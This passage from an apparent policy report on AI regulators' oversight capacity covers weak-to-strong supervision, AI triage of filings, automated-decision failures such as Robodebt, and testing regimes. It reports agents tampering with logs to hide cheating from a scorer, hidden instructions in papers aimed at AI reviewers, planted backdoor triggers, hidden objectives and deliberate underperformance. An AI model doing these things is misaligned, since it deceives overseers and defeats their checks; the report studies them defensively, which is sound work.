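Agents may also interfere with the rest of the record. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes that agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the scorer. METR judged that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An overseer should therefore have some records that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic on a separate machine, and compare them with the transcript.

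### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Most public bodies will check the newest models with older models and with people who, on some subjects, know less than either. The evidence on whether this can work is mixed.

Better information can make up for a weaker checker. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a cheaper judge given the source reached an F1 of 0.336, while the most capable judge reached 0.217 without it. An agency with legal access to logs and internal records could have a similar advantage over a more capable system.

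Arguments between strong models can also help a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The judges had not read the story but could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The quotations probably mattered a lot, since they gave the judges something reliable to check the arguments against.

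But the gap in ability between the overseer and the model can become too large for oversight to be reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and fitted curves to the results. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The estimate was 52% for a debate game but only 10% for a game in which the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. Games are a crude stand-in for regulation, but these results suggest that how well oversight works depends heavily on the task.

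Giving a judge more information doesn't always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave one the full statement of some arithmetic problems, the accuracy of the system that followed its advice fell from 88% to 86%, a drop small enough to be chance. A judge built by another company improved the answers when given the same information.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues more generally that theories of government assume people can follow the reasons of those in power, judge their record and object. If one side is vastly more capable than the other, he argues, these safeguards tend to fail together because they all need someone who understands what is going on. Rost mainly considers an AI that holds authority over people, and he offers no experiment. But an agency that uses one AI tool to find incidents, judge explanations and check repairs makes all three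 tasks depend on the same ability.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked in favourable conditions. One of them wrote, in a thread that The Code reproduced, that they had no strong reason to think their AI helpers would try to sabotage the investigation. The investigators could work out the overall story and much of the agents' reasoning, but the writer expected this kind of work to get harder.

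Supervision seems most feasible when evidence outside the model can settle the question. A weaker AI checker can read the network log to establish whether an agent contacted an outside server. But it can't verify that a new training method is safe if neither it nor the agency's experts understand the method. Its approval is then weak evidence, and limiting what the system may do is safer than relying on that approval.

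An agency can also measure how far a checking model can lag behind the models it checks. It could plant the same problems in transcripts from several generations of models, have one older model search them all, and compare the share it finds in each generation. If that share falls from 80% to 50% over two generations, the agency can estimate when the checker will stop being useful and replace it before then.

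## Using AI to handle reports, filings and complaints

An overseer also has to read ordinary paperwork. The EU AI Office receives safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and complaints, and more than 30 companies replied to its first formal questions.

Sorting reports is the simplest job to give an AI tool. A model can read each incident report as it arrives, note what kind of system was involved and who was hurt, and put the most serious reports at the top. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) describes a similar tool for a central bank in the Middle East. It reads complaints in Arabic or English, including scanned handwritten letters, and turns each into a structured record in seconds. At the end of 2025 the tool was still a proof of concept, and its expected benefits had not yet been confirmed.

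A tool can also compare a company's filings with earlier ones. When a company updates a 60-page safety framework, the tool can list every change, including any promise the company has removed. It can also check a filing against the company's conduct. For example, a company may claim that it blocks internet access during tests, even though it earlier reported an incident in which an agent went online during one.

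Patterns across complaints are harder for people to find. Forty customers in different countries might each report one odd payment by the same purchasing agent. One complaint would hardly justify an investigation, but forty would. Each official might read only one or two of them, however, and miss the pattern. If AI groups the complaints, an official still has to review them, because forty similar complaints may also come from one organised campaign.

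Models can draft questions for a company and summarise its answers. An official can fix a poor question in a few minutes, but a wrong summary is riskier because people read it instead of the original.

### What financial supervisors have found

Banking and securities regulators have years of experience with such tools, which they call suptech. Wellington and Resch cite the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which counted 197 financial authorities with at least one tool in use, up from 54 in 2022. Some of that growth probably reflects a wider survey. According to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, the report combines four years of data from 312 authorities, 148 of which took part in 2025.

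Estimates of how many financial supervisors use AI depend heavily on the question asked. *Closing the gap financial supervisors AI adoption*, by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, reports that only 2% of the 148 authorities surveyed in 2025, or about three, had sustained use of generative AI. Another 16% had limited deployment and 16% had pilots. But Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about 74% of 35 institutions used AI for supervision, most often to summarise, up from 24.2% a year earlier. An authority where a few officials summarise documents with a chatbot would count towards the 74% but not the 2%.

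*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 8 of 103 regulators had fully deployed AI for handling complaints and 13 were piloting it.

Some of the claimed time savings are large. Fernández and colleagues report that Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, cut the time it takes to check a green bond's sustainability claims from four hours to ten minutes, and that a central bank they interviewed cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. They don't explain how these savings were measured, and one of the organisations behind the article runs a platform for supervisory technology.

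Time savings on whole cases look smaller. When a eurozone bank wants to appoint a board member, supervisors must check that the person is suitable. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a tool called Heimdall that translates the candidate's questionnaire into English and flags possible problems. Hoppe (2025), writing for the ECB in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, reports that these checks took 109 days in 2023 and 97 days in 2024, a fall of 11%. Hoppe claims only that Heimdall contributed to the fall, and easier cases or extra staff could have contributed too.

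A tool that speeds up one step of a case does little to shorten the others. If reading takes 4 hours of a 40-hour case, cutting it to ten minutes shortens the case by less than 10%. According to an ECB account of its early AI tools, the main gain is depth, because supervisors can read more and connect more sources. That is plausible but harder to measure than time saved. To test for it, an agency could give the same cases to two teams, only one of which has the tool, and count the confirmed problems each team finds.

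The usual obstacles are poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff. Wellington and Resch report that Mongolia's financial regulator was still running core tasks in Excel. Authorities with advanced uses of AI had generally been experimenting with it for six to eight years, according to a World Bank summary in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report. A new AI regulator has no old systems to replace and can design its forms and database together, but it will need time to learn which tools it can trust.

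### Ten thousand reports

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 incident reports a year, of which 100 are serious. A tool catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 585 reports, 90 serious and 495 not, so about 15% of the flagged reports are serious. It misses 10 serious reports. At two hours a report, staff would need 1,170 hours to read the flagged reports, which is most of one person's working year. Reading all 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about 14 working years.

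An agency that can't hire 14 people can't read every report. In 1,170 hours without a tool, it could read 585 reports chosen at random and would find about six of the serious ones. It would find more if it chose reports by headline, but probably not fifteen times as many.

People who read every report would also miss some serious ones, especially when those are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading reports is a different task, but if staff missed serious reports at that higher rate, they would find only 70 of the 100 serious ones after reading all 10,000.

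The agency can also change how readily the tool flags a report. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and all three rows are invented.

| Serious reports caught | Others wrongly flagged | Reading time | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 198 | 556 hours | 20 |
| 90 | 495 | 1,170 hours | 10 |
| 99 | 1,980 | 4,158 hours | 1 |

Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 61 hours of reading for each extra serious report, and moving from the second to the third adds 332 hours. Those 332 hours may be worthwhile if "serious" means a possible pathogen, but not if it means an incorrect refund.

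The agency is responsible for the 10 missed reports. The caseworkers never saw them, and the company that supplied the tool didn't choose the setting. A named senior official at the agency should sign a record of the setting, the number of misses it is likely to cause and the reasons for accepting them. Otherwise the blame may fall on whichever junior employee handled the file last.

The agency can reduce the harm from a missed report by putting unflagged reports in a slower queue instead of closing them. It can also tell senders how it ranked their reports and let them ask for a person to read them. If 2% of the 9,415 senders asked, staff would have another 188 reports to read, which would take 377 hours. Senders who know that something terrible happened are the most likely to ask, so their requests may turn up more of the missed reports than a random check would. Reading 300 unflagged reports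 chosen at random would take 600 hours, and the sample would have only a 28% chance of including any of the 10 missed reports.

The 10 probably won't be typical either. A tool trained on past reports is most likely to miss new kinds of failure, which overseers of frontier AI especially want to see.

### Robodebt

Missing a report leaves a danger in place, but a false accusation can itself do harm. Governments learned this from software much simpler than today's models.

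From 2015 to 2019, Australia used its Robodebt scheme to look for welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

Robodebt's income averaging worked only for people with steady earnings, which many students and people in irregular work don't have, as the royal commission's expert wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Suppose a student earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then honestly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The average over the year is A$650 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$650 in every fortnight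 on benefits.

Australia's Robodebt royal commission found that the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding explanations, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Some of the alleged overpayments dated back to 2010-11, so people had to find old payslips to clear themselves.

Counts of the harm vary. JURIST reports 470,000 wrongful debts, Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices, and Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

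The government was slow to correct Robodebt. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Meanwhile, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The royal commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

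The Robodebt scheme didn't deliver the savings officials had promised. The final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme has a chapter on the scheme's costs, which included running it, holding inquiries, settling a class action and cancelling the debts. An agency that estimates how much a tool will save should subtract the likely cost of undoing the tool's mistakes.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

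Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

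Michigan's system lacked a person to check the evidence before an accusation went out. The state stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, and by 2017 the agency had reviewed the old ones. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants in 2022, nine years after the system started.

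The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that a foreign nationality could raise the score, and that officials saw the score without the reasons for it. The officials therefore had no easy way to notice that a score was unfair.

The software was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised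 about 40,000 parents as victims and was still compensating families in 2025.

### Why reviewers accept a tool's answer

Michigan's figures suggest that adding a person helps, but much less than one might hope. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so experiments give clearer evidence.

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to give a warning, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

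Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

Incentives, as well as laziness, can lead reviewers to accept a tool's output. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99% of the time, and will finish sooner. Disagreeing takes longer, and the reviewer may have to justify it to a manager. Reviewers are there to catch the tool's few errors, but those with a daily quota have little incentive to look for them.

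One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the tool's. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that steps like this reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, although participants liked them less. An agency can also track how often reviewers reject the tool's flags. In the example above, 85% of the flagged reports aren't serious, so reviewers should reject most of the flags. If they reject only half, either the tool has become much better or they are no longer checking carefully.

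### Elsa at the US drug regulator

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a generative AI assistant called Elsa. It could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help choose which factories to inspect. During the pilot, an FDA official said the technology let him do three-day review tasks in minutes.

That July, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. One employee considered its output unreliable whenever staff had no time to double-check it. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and the commissioner stressed that using it was voluntary. In December, the FDA announced that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa.

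None of this establishes Elsa's error rate, because staff remember the worst mistakes and a popular tool can still be inaccurate. The FDA could measure one important kind of error by checking whether 200 randomly chosen citations exist and support the sentences they are attached to. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 17 hours. Checking for errors can also use up the time Elsa saves. A summary that takes six minutes to produce and two hours to verify may be no faster than reading the document.

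### Safeguards for people and companies

The basic safeguard is to let tools rank cases but not decide them. This would have prevented Michigan's automatic findings, but it wouldn't have been enough in the Netherlands, where officials formally made the decisions. If nobody ever reads the lowest-ranked cases, the ranking has in effect decided them. So an agency needs rules for when someone will review those cases and who signs a penalty.

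That person should be able to give reasons from the evidence, without mentioning the score. A company can dispute and a court can review a reason like "The log shows that your agent entered the portal on 15 June", which isn't true of "Our system rated you high-risk". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that complex models make it hard to tell which inputs produced a result, a particular problem when a regulator refuses a licence and has to explain why.

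An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the tool's answer, and the agency should normally wait for the result before collecting a fine. Robodebt showed that winning individual appeals isn't enough, so the agency should also count successful appeals by cause and suspend the tool if the same fault keeps appearing. An outsider may have to force it to do so. One of the 57 recommendations from the royal commission into robodebt was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

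The agency also needs logs of its own work. A log that shows only that an official approved a penalty at 2:02 p.m. doesn't show whether she could have refused. Janssen argues that a record can establish that a person was able to intervene only if it shows that they had the authority and enough time to do so. For the agency's AI tool, that means recording what the official saw, how long she had the file open, which version of the tool she used and whether the rules let her overrule it. Even a complete log can contain false entries, so auditors should compare a sample of entries with the case files.

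Finally, staff must be able to work without the tool. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the term "collective forgetting" for an organisation's loss of the ability to do a process by hand after automating it. An agency could switch the tool off for one day every three months and have staff sort that day's reports themselves. They couldn't read everything, so they would need a simple rule for what to read first, such as any report of a death, an intrusion or a dangerous biological result. The exercise would also provide new human decisions to compare with the tool's.

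### When companies send more text

Companies have the same AI writing tools as their regulators. Suppose 30 companies each answer an information request in 50 pages. At two minutes a page, one official can read all the replies in 50 hours. If AI makes it easy for each company to send 500 pages, reading them takes 500 hours, and companies can hide an awkward fact more easily.

Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments to the US communications regulator on its 2017 internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student with automated software sent 7.7 million. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on health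 insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers asked to distinguish similar ones from human writing did no better than guessing. Weiss told the government and withdrew them.

An AI summariser helps an agency handle a large volume of documents, but it gives companies a reason to write for the summariser. In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to praise them. A company could hide instructions in a filing in the same way. The agency should give its tools only the text that a human reader would see, and treat hidden instructions as an attempt to mislead it.

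Page limits help too, as long as the agency can ask for the underlying records. It could require a two-page answer signed by a named executive, with logs and test results attached as data. The executive would be responsible for any omissions, and the agency could use software to search the attachments instead of relying on the company's description of them.

Requiring proof of identity from members of the public would stop most automated complaints, but it would also deter whistleblowers. The agency could instead accept anonymous complaints, group the near-identical ones and have someone read a few from each group. It shouldn't treat the size of a group as proof of anything, because one person may have sent all 5,000 copies of a complaint, and the only engineer who saw what happened may complain just once.

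## Choosing a mix of measures and testing whether it works

An agency that can't afford every measure should look for the step that limits all the others. Take the illustrative team of eight testers again, and add analysts who interpret the test results and case officers who take cases to a decision. A decision here means any written choice about a release, including a choice to do nothing. Each year the agency can:

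- get access to 24 releases
- test 20 of them, because vacancies and other duties take up a quarter of the testers' time
- interpret the results for 15
- bring 6 to a decision.

That leaves 18 releases without a decision. Nobody has tested 4 of them, nobody has interpreted the results for another 5, and the remaining 9 are waiting for a case officer. If the agency hired enough testers to test all 24 releases, it would still make only 6 decisions, and the number of uninterpreted results would grow from 5 a year to 9.

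Before it hires anyone, the agency should record what is holding up each waiting case. If most of them need a lawyer, the agency is short of staff. If a committee has to approve every decision and meets only every two months, monthly meetings might double the number of decisions at almost no cost. If no law allows a response, hiring case officers won't help either. And if none of the waiting cases turns out to need a response, the agency has been choosing the right six cases to decide, and should worry more about the releases that no analyst has looked at.

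### What £600,000 would buy

This example uses invented figures. Suppose staff time limits each step, and the agency gets an extra £600,000 a year. Each hire costs £150,000, including pension and equipment, so the money pays for four people. Each hire could secure access to 2 more releases a year, test 2.5 more, interpret 5 more or bring 2 more to a decision.

| Where the four people work | Capacity of that step before | Capacity after | Decisions a year |
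|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 24 | 32 | 6 |
| Testing | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Interpreting | 15 | 35 | 6 |
| Deciding | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the rates. Even if four new case officers made only one extra decision between them, they would still add more than four new staff would at any other step.

A second £600,000 should pay for three more case officers and one more analyst, which would bring both steps up to 20 releases, the most the testers can handle. If all the money went to case officers, they would soon run out of interpreted cases. Another tester would be useful only after the full £1.2 million had been spent.

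The agency could also reassign existing staff. If two of the eight testers became case officers, testing would fall to 15 releases, which is as many as the analysts can interpret, and decisions would rise from 6 to 10. The former testers may be slow at casework at first, but the change would not increase the salary bill.

### Reducing the work instead

Attenuators, which reduce what an overseer has to judge, can also relieve a narrow step, though they don't all relieve the same one.

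| Attenuator | What it saves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for models | All work on exempt models | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Standard format for safety documents | Reading and comparing | Anything outside the form's headings |
| Duty on the developer to prove its case | Testing | Dangers the developer didn't look for |
| Rules aimed at companies | Decisions, and disputes over which models count | One bad model at a careful company |

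Thresholds are usually based on the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds miss some capable models now and will cover too many later. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, soon matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far from the frontier, and regulators have to spend time on them.

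Even counting the operations is hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. Companies may then arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and the regulator has to audit them to find out, which takes up some of the time the threshold was meant to save.

If a threshold exempted 9 of the 24 releases, the agency could test the other 15 and interpret the results, though it would still reach decisions on only 6. It could also test two randomly chosen exempt models a year to check whether the threshold still tracks risk. That would take 24 person-weeks, a tenth of its testing time. If an exempt model did as well on the dangerous tasks as the covered ones, the threshold would need to change.

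Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They expect this to cover five to ten firms in the United States. Such rules can also address conduct that isn't tied to any one model, such as how a company protects its algorithms from theft. They would help the illustrative agency where it most needs help. If its 24 releases come from six companies, it can rule on each company's practices once a year with only six decisions, although it would still need some capacity to deal with an individual model that turned out to be dangerous.

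A spending threshold could miss a dangerous model from a company that spends very little. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, far below the $100 million threshold in the California bill. A company's total spending is harder to keep down because it includes staff, failed experiments and other models. But a small firm that modifies another company's open-weight model might still stay below any sensible threshold, so a regulator would also need a way to deal with individual models.

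A standard format for safety documents is the cheapest of the four measures. If it saved an analyst two days on each of 24 documents a year, it would save nearly ten working weeks, and officials could see immediately what had changed since the last version. But companies will put their effort into the headings on the form, so it should end with an open question about any other danger their own staff have raised.

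Requiring the developer to prove its case saves the agency the most testing, because the developer produces the evidence and the agency only checks it. Drug regulators work this way, as do British regulators of offshore oil platforms, who require operators to submit a "safety case", a written argument that they have controlled the main dangers. For the illustrative agency, though, this would save time on testing, where it already has spare capacity, and add work for its analysts, who are already fully occupied.

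A safety case can also be worthless if the people preparing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a model whose predecessors caused no disasters.

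### Where to start

A small country with no institute should probably leave the test laboratory until last, since developers have little reason to give it early access. It should first hire two or three people who can understand other institutes' results. *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations' recommendations for Europe, puts hiring AI experts at close to industry pay near the top, because governments need in-house expertise to carry out the other recommendations. The country can then ask partner institutes for their reports and incident alerts, find out which of its hospitals, power networks and ministries are most exposed, and decide who may disconnect an AI service in an emergency. It can also use government contracts to require suppliers to share information, which doesn't require a new law. Any tests it builds should cover something nobody else will test, such as whether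 safeguards work in the national language.

An institute without legal powers, such as AISI, is usually strongest at testing and weakest at getting anyone to act. It should first make a written agreement with a body that has legal powers, setting out what each kind of finding will lead to. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends such "if-then" triggers, under which a certain ability or pattern of incidents automatically brings in stricter controls, with a review every three or six months. The proposal is untested, but the triggers would at least let people debate the response before it is urgent. Next, the institute can use its record of what developers did about its findings to argue for legal rights to access and incident reports. It can put off hiring more testers until somebody is using the results it already produces.

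A regulator with powers but few specialists, such as the EU AI Office, should begin by filling its vacant technical posts, because anything else it does will create documents that someone has to understand. It can then use its powers to shift more of the work to companies by requiring them to use standard formats and supply evidence. It should also take one modest case through to a binding measure, which would reveal missing forms, slow approvals and legal doubts while little is at stake. After that, it can build tests for the one or two dangers it least wants to leave to others.

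### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Governments have started to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly through table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful results. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. Halfway through, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

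The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no assessment of which critical systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and negotiations with other countries went too slowly to help.

Groups in three countries ran into these problems, which suggests that the problems aren't limited to one government. But the organisers wrote a scenario in which the developer held most of the information, and AISI has an interest in concluding that governments need independent evaluators. The sessions are better evidence that ministers lack agreed thresholds, which is easy to check by asking ministers for them.

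American players, including former federal officials, fared no better in seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. They faced a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and ended in physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response in time for it to be useful. A two-hour game can't show how many days this would take in reality.

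Financial authorities have the better habit of testing the same weaknesses again. In 2026 the G7 countries' finance ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on all seven countries at once. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reports that the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations, and that the group has adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often. The scenario wasn't about AI, but UA.News' *G7 to hold exercises to counter AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that G7 finance leaders agreed in October to hold table-top exercises on AI-enabled attacks and to revise their response rules afterwards.

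### Timing an agency from alert to decision

A table-top exercise tests whether officials can reason about a crisis, but not whether the duty phone works or staff can open the logs. To test these, an agency should send a realistic alert through its ordinary channels without warning staff, and record the time of each step until somebody with authority signs a decision.

Suppose an alert arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday. A specialist works out what is wrong by 3 p.m., and the director signs an order at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The response takes 73 hours, 67 of them after the agency understands the problem. Faster technical analysis could save six hours at most, while giving a deputy the power to sign might save two days.

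The organisers should decide beforehand what would count as success. A security researcher quoted in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* says that people without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing to measure at the end. Hurley's other interviewees like to add obstacles, such as a senior manager stuck in a lift. Some alerts should be false alarms, or staff will learn that suspending the model is always the right answer. British organisers can draw scenarios from the government's AI risk register, which includes loss of control, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

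Real incidents also provide timings. In July 2026 AISI took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned behaviour but only an hour to stop the runs. It published a statement a week after the alert, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Most of the delay in stopping the runs came before AISI noticed the behaviour, so the live monitoring it has since introduced is the right kind of fix.

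### Planted flaws and reopened cases

Speed is of little use if the agency misses the problem. To check its testers, an agency can train a flaw into an open-weight model. The flaw might, for instance, make the model drop its safeguards when its input contains a certain phrase. The agency then puts the model in the queue under an ordinary name, and only two or three people need to know about the flaw.

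Covert tests have exposed failures in other kinds of inspection. In 2015, American undercover investigators reportedly got fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

Researchers have run similar tests on AI models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. In another exercise that year, run partly by AISI researchers, the searchers could not reliably distinguish models that underperformed on purpose from weaker ones. Even a good team will therefore miss some planted flaws, and the agency should find out how many and whether better access would help.

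Testing ten models with one planted flaw each would take 120 person-weeks, half of what the illustrative team has. Testing two models with five flaws each would take only 24, though a tester who finds one flaw may start to suspect the others. If the team finds 7 of the 10 flaws, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%, so one round can reveal a serious failure but not a small improvement. The agency should also track each finding after testing to see whether it reaches someone who can act on it.

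The agency can test its closed cases by giving outsiders the evidence without the conclusion and comparing their answers with its own. Cases that ended without action deserve the most attention, because nobody complains about a danger the agency missed. If the outsiders re-examine 20 cases and agree with the agency on all of them, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as 14%. At six decisions a year, the illustrative agency would need more than three years to collect 20 cases, so it would do better to exchange files with partner institutes and pool the results.

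### What national scorecards miss

Several published frameworks compare how well countries govern AI, but a good score doesn't prove that oversight works. Prabhakar and colleagues propose grading a country's official documents on 25 criteria in five categories, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). On legal force, the EU's AI Act would get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2. They say that the scores don't measure enforcement or results, and that a carefully drafted law can score well even if nobody enforces it properly.

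Averages can also hide a serious weakness. The framework weights its five categories equally, so a country that scored 5 in four of them and 1 in "effectiveness and feasibility" would average 4.2. But when every case must pass through several steps, the worst step limits the whole process, as it did for the agency with six decisions. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to look at the categories before the total.

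In Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment of 24 countries, sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only about 40% had them for responding to incidents and learning from them. Seven had them for resources and the capacity to implement policy, and seven for sharing warnings and holding joint exercises across borders. Many governments therefore seem better prepared to notice a problem than to deal with it. The assessment relies on public information, though, so a country with a well-written emergency plan might rank above one with a practised team whose work isn't published.

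The Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments, but it measures their ability to use AI for public benefit, which is a different skill from overseeing the companies that build it.

### Three indicators, and how to fake them

The questions that these frameworks leave out are ones an agency can answer from its own records.

| Indicator | How to count it | How to improve it without improving oversight |
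|---|---|---|
| Time to a finding | From the day the model is available to the day the agency tells someone who can act | Start the clock late |
| Share of releases tested in time | Out of all relevant releases, including those the agency never saw | Drop the slow tests |
| Share of findings acted on | Only fixes that the agency has confirmed in the public version | Report mostly small faults that are easy to fix |

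A measure of speed depends heavily on when the clock starts. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. That is quick for the public, but AISI may already have had the model for some time, so the six days don't show how long the work took. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some English hospitals responded to a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours by leaving them in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when they came through the door. An AI agency could delay the start of the clock in the same way by leaving a model "under preliminary review".

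The total used to calculate the second indicator matters just as much. If the illustrative agency finishes 12 tests before release, it can claim a rate of 60% by counting only the 20 models it tested, but the honest rate is 50% because it had access to 24. The rate is lower still if some developers gave it no access. The agency should publish the share of planned tests it completed beside the share it completed on time, because an agency could meet 95% of its deadlines by running only half of its planned tests.

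Anyone can check whether an agency's reports lead to decisions by taking those from two years ago and asking what happened after each one. If nobody inside the agency can say, it has been producing reports without using them for oversight. Some reports rightly lead to no action, but a named official should then record the reason in a dated note.

An agency's averages can improve just because a larger share of its cases are simple. Suppose that in one year an agency closes 8 simple cases in 5 days each and 2 hard ones in 80 days each, an average of 20 days. The next year it closes 18 simple cases in 6 days each and 2 hard ones in 100 days each. The average falls to about 15 days, although the agency has become slower at both kinds. The agency should report hard and simple cases separately, and someone outside it should decide which cases are hard before the work begins.
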